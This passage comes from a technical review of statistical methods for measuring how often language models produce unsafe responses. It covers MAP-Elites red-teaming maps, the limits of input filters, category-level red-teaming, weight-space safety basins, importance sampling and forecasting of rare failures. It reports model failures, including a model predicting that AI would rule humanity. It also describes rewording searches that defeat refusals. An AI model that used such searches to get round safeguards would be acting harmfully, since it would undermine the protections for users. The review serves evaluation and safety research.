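3. Send the new prompt to the model under test and score the response.
4. Store the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there.
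5. Return to step 2, for a total of 15,000 rounds.

The score, called Alignment Deviation, comes from two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They rate each response in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating becomes the score:

$$\text{AD}(x) = \max_{c} \; \text{JudgeScore}_c(x)$$

Munshi and colleagues define a basin as a group of adjoining cells that all score above 0.5. A score of 0.9 means the judges rated one response as very harmful or were very sure that it was, not that the prompt fails 90% of the time.

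| Model | Cells filled | Cells above 0.5 | Share of filled cells | Share of all 625 | Mean score | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 59.2% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 23.4% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

For Llama-3-8B, the unsafe cells form almost a single basin, crossed by a few narrow bands of lower scores. The map for GPT-OSS-20B is a patchwork, with one cluster of high scores where requests are direct and claim little or moderate authority, another at the highest level of authority, and safe cells between them. GPT-5-Mini has no basins. Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form continuous, structured landscapes and that each model's landscape has its own shape.

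### What a cell above the threshold means

Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring prompt, so a score above 0.5 means that the search found at least one failure of that style, not that such failures are common. In the Llama-3-8B run, the search tested about 38 prompts for every cell it filled. If every prompt had a 5% chance of drawing a response above 0.5, 38 attempts in each cell would put 86% of the cells above the threshold. The real search did not spread its attempts evenly, and it built on its own successes, but the calculation shows that a map can be mostly unsafe even when each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure.

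Chance adds to the problem, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.7 and the algorithm stores a prompt after scoring it once. The same prompt could have scored differently on another attempt. Researchers who use MAP-Elites in robotics know this weakness well. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extract-QD Framework* that MAP-Elites tends to keep "lucky" solutions whose single score was unusually good, and that only luckier ones can then replace them. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluated the solutions that MAP-Elites had kept in a simulated walking task and found that they performed worse than their stored scores. Flageat, Huber and colleagues propose spending a quarter of the budget on retesting stored solutions. Retesting would help here too, by separating prompts that fail reliably from those that failed once.

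The share of unsafe cells also depends on the search method. With the same budget of 15,000 queries, PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly refines prompts to use against another, filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B. Of these, 73 (18.5%) scored above 0.5, compared with 64.3% for MAP-Elites on the same model. Munshi and colleagues count the higher share as a strength of MAP-Elites, which did find twice as many unsafe cells. But a share that varies this much with the search method can't measure how much of the model's behaviour is unsafe. Dividing by all 625 cells doesn't solve the problem, because it treats every unexplored cell as safe.

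Area on the grid does not correspond to mass either. Randomly generated prompts for Llama-3-8B filled only 33 cells with the full budget, so most of the grid contains styles that the random generator almost never produced. The same method filled just five cells for GPT-OSS-20B, which is hard to explain when a prompt's position depends only on the prompt. The paper's results for one attack on Llama-3-8B are also inconsistent, because they list 173 cells above 0.5 while the reported coverage amounts to only 45 filled cells.

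GPT-5-Mini's peak score was exactly 0.50 under MAP-Elites and under both of the other attack methods tried on it. Another attack also peaked at 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, which reached 1.00 under MAP-Elites. Real limits on harmful behaviour are unlikely to fall on the same round number so often, so the way the judges' scores are combined is a more plausible cause. Each judge gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and a confidence score. If the verdict counts for half of the total, a response that both judges call safe can't score above 0.50, and the ceiling would mean only that neither judge called any stored response unsafe. If the score is instead an average of the two judges, 0.50 could mean that one judge rated a response as a serious failure and the other rated it as no failure.

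Either way, the threshold of 0.50 is exactly at the ceiling of GPT-5-Mini's scores, which average 0.47 and never exceed 0.50. More than 70% of the model's filled cells must therefore score above 0.40. It has no basins at the 0.50 threshold, but lowering the threshold to 0.40 would place most of its map in basins. Bhatt and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30 in a separate, much smaller run on GPT-5-Mini and counted seven of 14 filled cells as unsafe.

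The scoring method also affects the counts for the other models. When Munshi and colleagues replaced the ten-category score with a toxicity score, the number of cells above 0.5 fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. A toxicity score tends to miss harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone.

All three maps also contain horizontal bands, where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the models have thresholds for recognising authority. The bands could also come from the language model that assigns the coordinates, for instance if it mostly assigns round numbers and leaves few prompts in between. Applying a second scoring model to the same prompts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

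The maps still show an evaluator where to look. They establish that Llama-3-8B can fail across a very wide range of styles, and they provide 370 prompts to test again. To find the mass of a region, the evaluator would need a different experiment that draws prompts by a fixed rule and keeps the safe results as well as the unsafe ones.

### Whether an input filter can remove a region

Bhatt and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote *Manifold of Failure*, prove that a continuous input filter can't make every response safe without changing some safe prompts. An input filter is a function $D$ that rewrites a prompt before it reaches the model, and it is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites. The proofs are correct, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified them, but they establish little about whether a filter can remove a basin.

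The argument is about a continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged, where safe means that the score $f$ is below $\tau$. If the space of prompts is connected, some point $z$ has a score of exactly $\tau$ and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the filter is continuous and leaves those prompts unchanged, it must leave $z$ unchanged too. The score of $z$ therefore stays at $\tau$, so no such filter can bring every score strictly below the threshold.

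The theorem does not guarantee that filtering leaves a basin, which consists of prompts that score above the threshold. For example, if prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5, a filter could move every prompt above 0.5 to exactly 0.5. The theorem would still hold, because this filter is continuous and leaves safe prompts alone, but no prompt would score above 0.5 afterwards, so no basin would remain.

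The second result limits how far the filter can lower scores near $z$. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the score changes with distance, and let $K$ be the most by which the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts. Since the filter leaves $z$ in place, it can't send a nearby prompt $x$ further from $z$ than $K$ times the original distance. The score after filtering must then satisfy

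$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LK \, d(x, z)$$

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues made a map with 82 filled cells on the same kind of grid and measured $L$ at 23.63. Across the filters they simulated, $K$ ranged from 1 to 8.60. Scores can't fall below zero, so with a threshold of 0.5 the inequality rules something out only within about 0.02 of $z$ when $K$ is 1, and within about 0.002 when $K$ is 8.60, both less than the 0.04 width of a grid cell. Beyond those distances the inequality holds whatever the filter does, so it means very little that it held for all 82 cells under every filter.

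Only the third result is about prompts that stay unsafe. A prompt is certain to remain above the threshold if

$$f(x) > \tau + \ell (K + 1) \, d(x, z)$$

where $\ell$ is the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its filtered version. The reasoning is that the filter can move $x$ by at most $(K+1)$ times its distance from $z$, and so can lower its score by at most $\ell(K+1)$ times that distance.

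As Bhatt and colleagues state, no prompt can meet this condition if $\ell$ is as large as $L$. The score would have to rise from $z$ faster than its maximum rate. For one filter on the GPT-3.5 Turbo map, $\ell$ and $L$ were both 23.63 and $K$ was 3.61, so the required rate was about 109, more than four times the fastest rate on the map.

The result therefore applies only when $\ell$ is much smaller than $L$, meaning that the filter moves prompts mainly in directions that barely change their scores. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the score rises at a rate of about 5 where the boundary is steepest. They assume a hypothetical filter with $\ell \approx 1$ and $K = 1$, which gives $\ell(K+1) = 2$ and satisfies the condition. If $K$ were 4 or more, $\ell(K+1)$ would be at least 5 and the condition would fail.

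The experiments add little support. In the main tests the "filter" changes nothing, so the unsafe cells must remain unsafe, and the perfect match between prediction and result follows from the definitions. Another test simulated a filter that moved every point on the GPT-3.5 Turbo map almost at right angles to the direction that would lower its score. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did. This test does check the mathematics, but a filter designed to improve safety would not move points this way.

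Other filters simulated on the same map did much better. Of 66 unsafe cells, 55 remained unsafe when the filter could move a prompt by one grid step, 29 with three steps, 3 with five and none with eight. These filters are not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bhatt and colleagues list other practical defences that their results do not cover, including safety training, classifiers that reject prompts, and filters on the model's output.

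The data also cast doubt on the assumption that the score is smooth. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate of $L$ rose from 11.44 with nine filled cells to 23.63 with 82. A grid of this size can produce a value of at most about 25, when one cell scores 0 and its neighbour scores 1. When the score jumps by nearly its full range between neighbouring cells, there is little reason to believe the underlying surface is smooth. More testing on a finer grid could raise the estimate further.

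### Regions described in words

A region can also be a category of requests that anyone can read and recognise. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Rahn, Qi and colleagues search for categories of ordinary queries that often lead a model to break a rule about its character. An example category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Each sentence is an attribute, and adding attributes makes the category narrower.

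To make the categories realistic, the researchers collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten attributes of each. They used the results to train two models, one that writes plausible categories and one that writes queries to fit a category. For each of 12 principles taken from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, such as "The assistant should not be racist", they also trained a reward model to score how badly a response breaks the principle. The score of a category $c$ is the average over $k = 16$ newly written queries $x_i$, each with one response $y_i$:

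$$R_{\text{mean}}(c) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i)$$

This average is the main difference from *Manifold of Failure*, where one bad prompt is enough to mark a cell. Here a category scores high only if queries across it tend to produce bad responses.

The researchers developed two search methods. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce higher-scoring categories. It does not train the query writer, so the queries stay natural and varied. Query-Category Iteration keeps a small pool of the worst-scoring exchanges found so far, and a language model describes what their queries have in common. The algorithm then tests queries from that category, from broader versions of it with some attributes removed, and from random categories, and updates the pool.

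With 102,400 queries to the target model, reinforcement learning and iteration both beat random sampling in all 12 comparisons across four models and three principles. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the best category scored 2.87 with random sampling, 11.7 with reinforcement learning and 10.9 with iteration. The scores are in arbitrary units and can be compared only within one principle. Reinforcement learning had a higher final score than iteration in seven of the 12 comparisons, but iteration usually needed fewer queries to find good categories.

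These scores come from searches that allowed openly hostile queries, and many of the resulting categories look like attempts to break the model's safeguards. To find ordinary queries, the researchers added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too directly for bad behaviour. The filtered searches found surprising failures in all seven models.

| Model | Category of query | What the model often did |
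|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Casual essays in Chinese about the Spring Festival | Described its own childhood in China |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Short lists of grey-market car businesses, a legal trade | Suggested serious crimes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lists in Russian of the drawbacks of Paris | Blamed "aggressive migrants" |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Lists of items for surviving prison | Recommended illegal weapons |
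| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Very long-range technology forecasts in Chinese | Predicted that AI would rule humanity |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | Technical help with Wi-Fi access | Suggested breaking into the network |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Poems in Chinese comparing Christianity with paganism | Insulted pagan religions |

Several of the categories combine a topic with a language and a format. According to Rahn and colleagues' summary of the work, queries about the future of technology are far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy when they are in Chinese and ask for a sequential list. The researchers suspect that models learn such accidental associations from separate training datasets.

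The researchers also tested the edges of one region, measuring distance as the number of attributes that differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku presented migrants as a problem in response to 29.2% of newly generated queries in the category about Paris. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Russian with Ukrainian or German, or Paris with Rome or Tokyo. All 20 changes lowered the rate. In a similar test on the Claude Opus 4.1 category, the average score fell steadily as they removed attributes at random.

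Like the 6% in the bookshop example, the 29.2% is an average over prompts and responses, not a mass. It could mean that 29% of the queries always fail or that every query fails 29% of the time, and sampling each query repeatedly would show which. The search also selects for lucky results. The random baseline chose the best of about 6,400 categories using 16 responses each, so the winner's true average is probably lower than its score, though the error should be smaller than if each category were judged on a single response.

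A category's score also leaves out how often people ask such questions. Categories with many attributes tend to fail most reliably, but they cover fewer queries. To estimate how often a category causes failures in real use, a developer has to multiply its failure rate by its share of traffic. A broad category that fails 1% of the time can therefore cause more harm than a narrow one that fails 30% of the time.

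### Safety basins in a model's weights

The word "basin" has another meaning in research on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) hold the test prompts fixed and change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They add a random change $\hat{d}$, scaled to the size of each layer, and vary its strength $\alpha$ in both directions from zero. At each strength, they count how many of 80 harmful requests the altered model fails to refuse, using refusal phrases to identify refusals.

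All four models they tested, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families, stayed about as safe as the original under small changes and then lost their safety abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the area of small changes a safety basin. This basin is a safe area, the opposite of a basin in *Manifold of Failure*. They measure it with VISAGE, the average safety margin over random changes:

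$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\, 0.5)}\left[S_{\max} - S(\alpha)\right]$$

where $S(\alpha)$ is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, $S_{\max}$ is 100, and the average covers only changes for which $S(\alpha)$ is below $S_{\max}$. Before any change, at most 2.5% of 520 harmful requests succeeded against any of the four models, but their VISAGE scores differed, with Llama 3 highest and Vicuna lowest.

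A wide safety basin is evidence that a model can tolerate some changes to its weights, including modest fine-tuning, but not that it refuses rewordings of a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found that prompts designed to defeat the safeguards of Llama 2 and Vicuna could succeed against the original models, which sit at the centre of their safety basins, and that slight changes to the weights made many of those attacks fail.

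## Sampling rewordings and estimating how often they fail

The most direct way to find the mass of a failure region is to draw rewordings of the seed by a fixed rule, send them to the model and count the failures. A full run has six steps:

1. Generate rewordings of the seed.
2. Remove any that make a different request, using the meaning filters described earlier.
3. Remove or count duplicates.
4. Sample one or more responses to each rewording.
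5. Have a judge label each response safe or unsafe.
6. Estimate the failure rate and its uncertainty.

The result depends on what wrote the rewordings and on how the evaluator divided the responses among them, as well as on the model.

### Generating the rewordings

The simplest generators apply rules, such as swapping words for synonyms or turning a command into a question. An evaluator can rerun them exactly and calculate how likely each output is, but the results stay close to the seed. Back-translation, which translates the seed into another language and back, changes the sentence structure more, but each language yields only a few versions, and some lose details of the request.

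Many recent studies use a language model instead. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 for a single list of 25 rewordings of each request. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o for ten at a time and repeated this 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave about 1,000 rewordings per request. A model writing a list tends to avoid repeating earlier items, so a list is more varied than separate draws would be. But its items are not independent, and most of the formulas below assume that they are.

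Evaluators can also specify the type of change. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reworded the prompts for 120 tasks using 26 types of paraphrase in six groups. If evaluators set a quota for each type, the type the generator produces most often can't dominate the sample, and they can compare failure rates between types.

Removing duplicates changes what the mass measures. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 rewordings of the bookshop question, of which 300 are "How does it end?" and the other 700 are all different. If "How does it end?" fails, the mass is at least 30% with duplicates included, but may be as low as 0.14% (1 of 701 distinct texts) with them removed. An evaluator who tests each distinct text once and records how often it came up can report both figures.

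### Working back from answers to questions

Plain paraphrases cover only the part of a neighbourhood closest to the seed prompt. To reach further, Addepalli and colleagues had a model without safety training answer each seed, then had a second model write questions that would fit those answers. The new questions picked up details from the answers, so they were more varied than paraphrases. The researchers did not tune the questions against the model under test or tell the second model to defeat any safeguard.

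They generated about 1,000 questions per seed in this way and compared them with about 1,000 paraphrases. In one test they sent each question to GPT-4 four times and counted it as a failure if at least three responses were unsafe. At least one question generated from answers failed for 82% of the seeds, compared with 41% for paraphrases. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these scores don't describe current models, but they still show how results depend on the counting rule. The next table gives results at temperature 0, with one response per question.

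| Model and method | Seeds with at least 1 failure | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average failures per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from answers | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrases | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5, from answers | 99% | 89% | 53% | 123 |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrases | 92% | 84% | 69% | 264 |

GPT-4o refused every seed in its original wording and failed on only 3.6% of the questions. The 89% figure is much higher because it counts every seed with at least one failure. For GPT-3.5, working back from answers found a failure for more seeds, but paraphrasing produced more than twice as many failures in total. GPT-3.5 already answered 29% of the seeds as originally worded, which may be why small changes to the wording also failed so often.

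A question built from the details of an answer may also ask for something different from the seed, so the 82% covers a wider set of related requests and is not a failure rate for rewordings. The share of seeds with a failure fell when Addepalli and colleagues kept only questions with a higher cosine similarity to the seed, but it was still about 80% for GPT-3.5 at a similarity of 0.7. Part of the fall is automatic, because a stricter cut-off leaves fewer questions and so fewer chances to find a failure.

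The first model also produced only about 26 distinct answers per seed on average, and the researchers reused these to reach 1,000 questions. Questions written from the same answer are likely to fail or succeed together, so the 1,000 questions provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

### Dividing a budget between wordings and responses

Suppose an evaluator draws $k$ rewordings independently and samples $m$ responses to each. The estimated failure rate $\hat\mu$ is the share of all $km$ responses that are unsafe, and its variance has two parts:

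$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{km}$$

The first part comes from differences between wordings, and $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$ is the variance of the failure probability $p(x)$ across the neighbourhood. The second comes from chance differences between responses to the same wording, and $\sigma^2_{\text{response}}$ is the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$. *Brittlebench* (2026) derives a similar split across benchmark questions, altered versions of them and repeated runs, and shows that it matches a standard analysis of variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that each part shrinks only when the evaluator averages over more of the units that cause it. Extra responses to the same rewordings therefore do not reduce the first part.

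In the bookshop mixture from the previous section, for example, 21% of the rewordings fail at rates from 10% to 90%. The mixture's variance is 0.030 between wordings and 0.026 between responses. An evaluator who can collect 200 responses could allocate them in several ways.

| Plan | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 rewordings, 1 response each | 1.7 percentage points |
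| 20 rewordings, 10 responses each | 4.0 percentage points |
| 1 rewording, 200 responses | 17.4 percentage points |

For a fixed number of responses, collecting one response to each of many rewordings always gives the best estimate of the average failure rate. An evaluator who chooses the second plan but treats the 200 responses as independent tests will report an error of about 1.7 points instead of 4.0. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating a failure rate for each of the 20 rewordings and basing the uncertainty on how much those rates vary.

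The balance between the two kinds of variation differs from task to task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) gave ten creative prompts to 12 models, 100 times each. For originality, the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance and repeated sampling 11%. For the number of ideas in each response, the figures were 4% and 34%. The prompts were different tasks unrelated to safety, so these numbers can't be carried over to refusals. A small pilot run can estimate both variances for a given seed.

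*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) provides larger two-stage data on harmful requests, with 100 variants of each request and 300 sampled responses to each variant. Most of the variants added random noise to the model's embeddings instead of rewording the request, but the same statistics apply. Variants of the same request had very different failure probabilities. A linear model explained 69% of this variation in new data, using only the state of the network after it had read the variant and before it began to respond. Chance differences between responses could not be predicted this way, so most of the variation must have come from the variants themselves.

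### What zero failures can rule out

The highest failure probability still compatible with a clean run of $N$ independent responses, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the chance of such a run, $(1-p)^N$, equal to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 100 responses without a failure, the failure probability could still be about 3%. After 10,000, it could still be 0.03%, or about 300 failures per million uses.

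If all 100 responses were to one wording, the 3% limit applies to that wording's failure probability, and the other wordings remain untested. If the responses were to 100 randomly drawn rewordings, the limit applies to the average failure probability across the neighbourhood, and an individual rewording might still fail every time.

When some responses fail, an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of failure rates compatible with the count. For the 12 failures among 200 single responses in the bookshop example, the interval runs from about 3% to 10%. With several responses per rewording, it is too narrow for the average failure rate over the neighbourhood, for the reason given above.

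Small regions are easy to miss. If a region has a mass of 1%, each randomly drawn rewording has a 99% chance of falling outside it. A study with 25 rewordings therefore has a 78% chance of missing the region entirely ($0.99^{25}$), and one with 200 has about a 13% chance. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 rewordings.

Even these figures assume that a rewording inside the region always fails. If it fails half the time, an evaluator who samples 1,000 responses will see no failure from the region 0.7% of the time with one response to each of 1,000 rewordings, 14% of the time with five responses to each of 200, and 78% of the time with 40 responses to each of 25. Sampling one response per rewording is therefore the best way to find failures, but it isn't enough to tell which rewordings exceed the failure threshold. A sensible plan is to screen many rewordings once, then sample new responses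 both to the ones that failed and to a random selection of those that passed, because some rewordings above the threshold will pass the first test by chance.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study the number of responses to a prompt until the first unsafe one. A run of 100 safe responses shows only that this number is above 100, though evaluators sometimes record it as a failure rate of zero. They treat such a run as a censored observation, as medical researchers do when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. They train a model to predict the number from the prompt, then calibrate the prediction into a lower bound that holds for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%. The method works even when successive responses depend on each other, but the evaluator has to set the maximum number of responses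 for each prompt before sampling begins. The guarantee is an average over prompts of the same kind, so a particular prompt can produce an unsafe response much sooner than its bound indicates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how much error the mistake causes. They used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. The simple method treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate, so a request with no failures contributes nothing to the forecast. Its predictions were wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a smooth distribution of failure rates to all the requests together, which allows for small rates among those that had not yet failed. This reduced the average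 error to 1.7 points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

Forecasts over a longer range are less reliable. When Biroli used the same approach to forecast from 100 variants to 10,000 on two Qwen models, the estimates of the share of requests that had not yet failed were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A five-parameter statistical model that also describes how failure rates vary among variants of one request was off by a factor of about 1.2.

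### Importance sampling for rare failures

An evaluator who wants to see ten failures from a prompt that fails once in 100,000 times needs about a million responses. Angell and colleagues avoid most of this cost with importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where failures are common, and then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If $M$ is the original model, $U$ is the unsafe version and $J$ is the judge's label, the failure probability of prompt $x$ can be written in two ways:

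$$p(x) = \sum_y M(y \mid x)\, J(x,y) = \sum_y U(y \mid x)\, \frac{M(y \mid x)}{U(y \mid x)}\, J(x,y)$$

The second version is an average over responses from $U$, so the evaluator can estimate it from $N$ such responses:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{M(y_i \mid x)}{U(y_i \mid x)}\, J(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim U(\cdot \mid x)$$

Suppose the unsafe bookshop chatbot writes a particular spoiler one time in ten, and the original writes it one time in 100,000. Each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The spoiler appears about 100 times in 1,000 responses from the unsafe version, for a total of 0.01 failures. Dividing by 1,000 gives one in 100,000, the correct rate for the original.

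The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every unsafe response that the original can. The error in a single estimate depends on how similar the two versions' failures are. If the unsafe version nearly always names the culprit, while the original's rare failures are summaries of the last chapter, most samples will contain too few summaries and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally a summary will appear with a huge weight and make the estimate far too high.

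Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version as close to the original as they can. They weaken its tendency to refuse by adjusting its internal activations. They can also mix its token probabilities with the original's, or have it write only the first part of a response and the original write the rest. They use an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose the combination expected to give the least variable estimates. A stronger adjustment produces more failures, but also more that the original would almost never write.

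The researchers checked the method against the 10,000 direct responses per request mentioned earlier. Llama-3.1-8B and at least one other model looked much safer when they gave one greedy response.

| Model | Requests that fail with one greedy response | Requests with at least one failure in 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
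| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Estimates from 1,000 importance samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct responses, and the researchers estimated that the method was 10 to 20 times more efficient overall. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when failures were rarest.

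However, the main comparison left out every request with no failures among the 10,000 direct responses. Low estimates are also hard to check because the baseline is itself uncertain. For example, ten failures in 10,000 responses are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The agreement is good evidence for estimates down to about one in 1,000, but weak evidence for estimates below one in 10,000.

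Logit path extrapolation, another method from 2026, also needs an unsafe version of the model. It blends the scores that the original and unsafe models give to each possible next token, measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. It then extends the line to the original model alone to estimate that model's failure rate. Among prompts that had not failed in 100 responses on Qwen 3 4B, the method identified those that fail at least once in 100,000 responses as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses.

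It also beat importance sampling in that test, but the importance sampling used a fully weakened model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The test scored how well each method ranked prompts, and a method can rank prompts well while getting their failure rates wrong. Importance sampling is also mathematically guaranteed to be right on average, whereas nothing guarantees that the line stays straight in the region nobody has measured.

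### How far 25 rewordings moved the failure rate

Angell and colleagues used a method that estimates small probabilities with less compute, so they could measure all 7,725 of their rewordings. They found that ordinary rewordings can change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. The paper gives figures for two requests, both asking for help treating people with prejudice.

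| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phi-4 | 0.000000000005 | 0.0015 |
| First | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000014 | 0.0014 |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second | Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Second | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00020 | 0.45 |

The smallest values should not be taken literally, since no one could confirm a rate of five in a trillion by direct sampling. The estimate of zero means only that nothing in the sample counted as a failure, so the model could still fail.

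The high values are more trustworthy because the researchers checked them directly. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 new responses each to the original wording and to the rewording with the highest estimated failure rate. The share of requests with at least one failure rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures compare each original with the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording may be no riskier than the original.

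Some of the change may also come from rewordings that alter the request. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent, but one of the ten examples in the paper drops the original's explicit violence and asks only about a confrontation.

The study covers single-turn conversations with small open models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed product.

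Every number also depends on one automated judge, whose errors matter most when failures are rare. In Biroli's experiments, one judge flagged 4.4% of responses as unsafe and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. People who checked samples without knowing the labels agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

### Why the worst rewording gets worse with more tries

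As evaluators try more rewordings, the worst one they have found can only stay the same or get worse. In the bookshop mixture, the average failure rate is always 6%, but the expected failure probability of the worst rewording is 24% after five draws, 63% after 25 and 88% after 100. Two evaluators who tried 5 and 100 rewordings on the same chatbot could reach very different conclusions from the worst case alone. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of rewordings tried alongside the worst case.

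Sampling more responses to each request has a similar effect. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found that the share of requests with at least one unsafe response from Qwen2.5-7B kept rising with the number of samples on all four benchmarks they used.

Noise exaggerates the worst case further, because the rewording with the highest observed failure rate tends to be one that failed unusually often by chance. An evaluator can correct for this by re-estimating that rewording's failure probability from new responses, as Angell and colleagues did.

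A search that uses earlier results to write better attacks will find bad rewordings even faster. But it can't be used to estimate how likely a failure is in ordinary use, as *SCARCE* (2026) points out for several well-known attack programs.

### Forecasting the worst case on untested prompts

If an evaluator knows how failure probabilities are distributed over a neighbourhood, the growth of the worst case becomes predictable. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

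$$\Pr\left[\max_{i \le n} p(x_i) > \tau\right] = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of rewordings exceed the threshold, the chance is 22% for 25 new rewordings and 87% for 200.

Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They used a random 30% to estimate $F$ and forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close at several thresholds. But with 25 rewordings per request, a random split puts some rewordings of almost every request in both parts, so the test shows only that the forecast works for new wordings of requests the evaluator has already examined. To test it on new requests, they would need to keep all the rewordings of each request on the same side of the split.

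This method can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt already tested, because $F(\tau)$ is 1 above that point and the formula gives zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* goes further by using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers first convert each failure probability to a score, and then assume that for high scores the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$, follows a straight line:

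$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ to get the score that only one prompt in $n$ should exceed, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert that score back to a probability.

This means that $-\log p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst one in 100 rewordings fails more than 1% of the time and the worst one in 1,000 fails more than 5% of the time. The forecast is then about 14% for the worst one in 10,000 and about 28% for the worst one in 100,000.

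The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

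Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one exact sentence chosen in advance, which is quick to calculate but misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched each response for a keyword. The forecasts of the worst failure probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed 50%. Importance sampling could use a judge's verdict on the whole response instead of the fixed sentence, so the two methods would complement each other.

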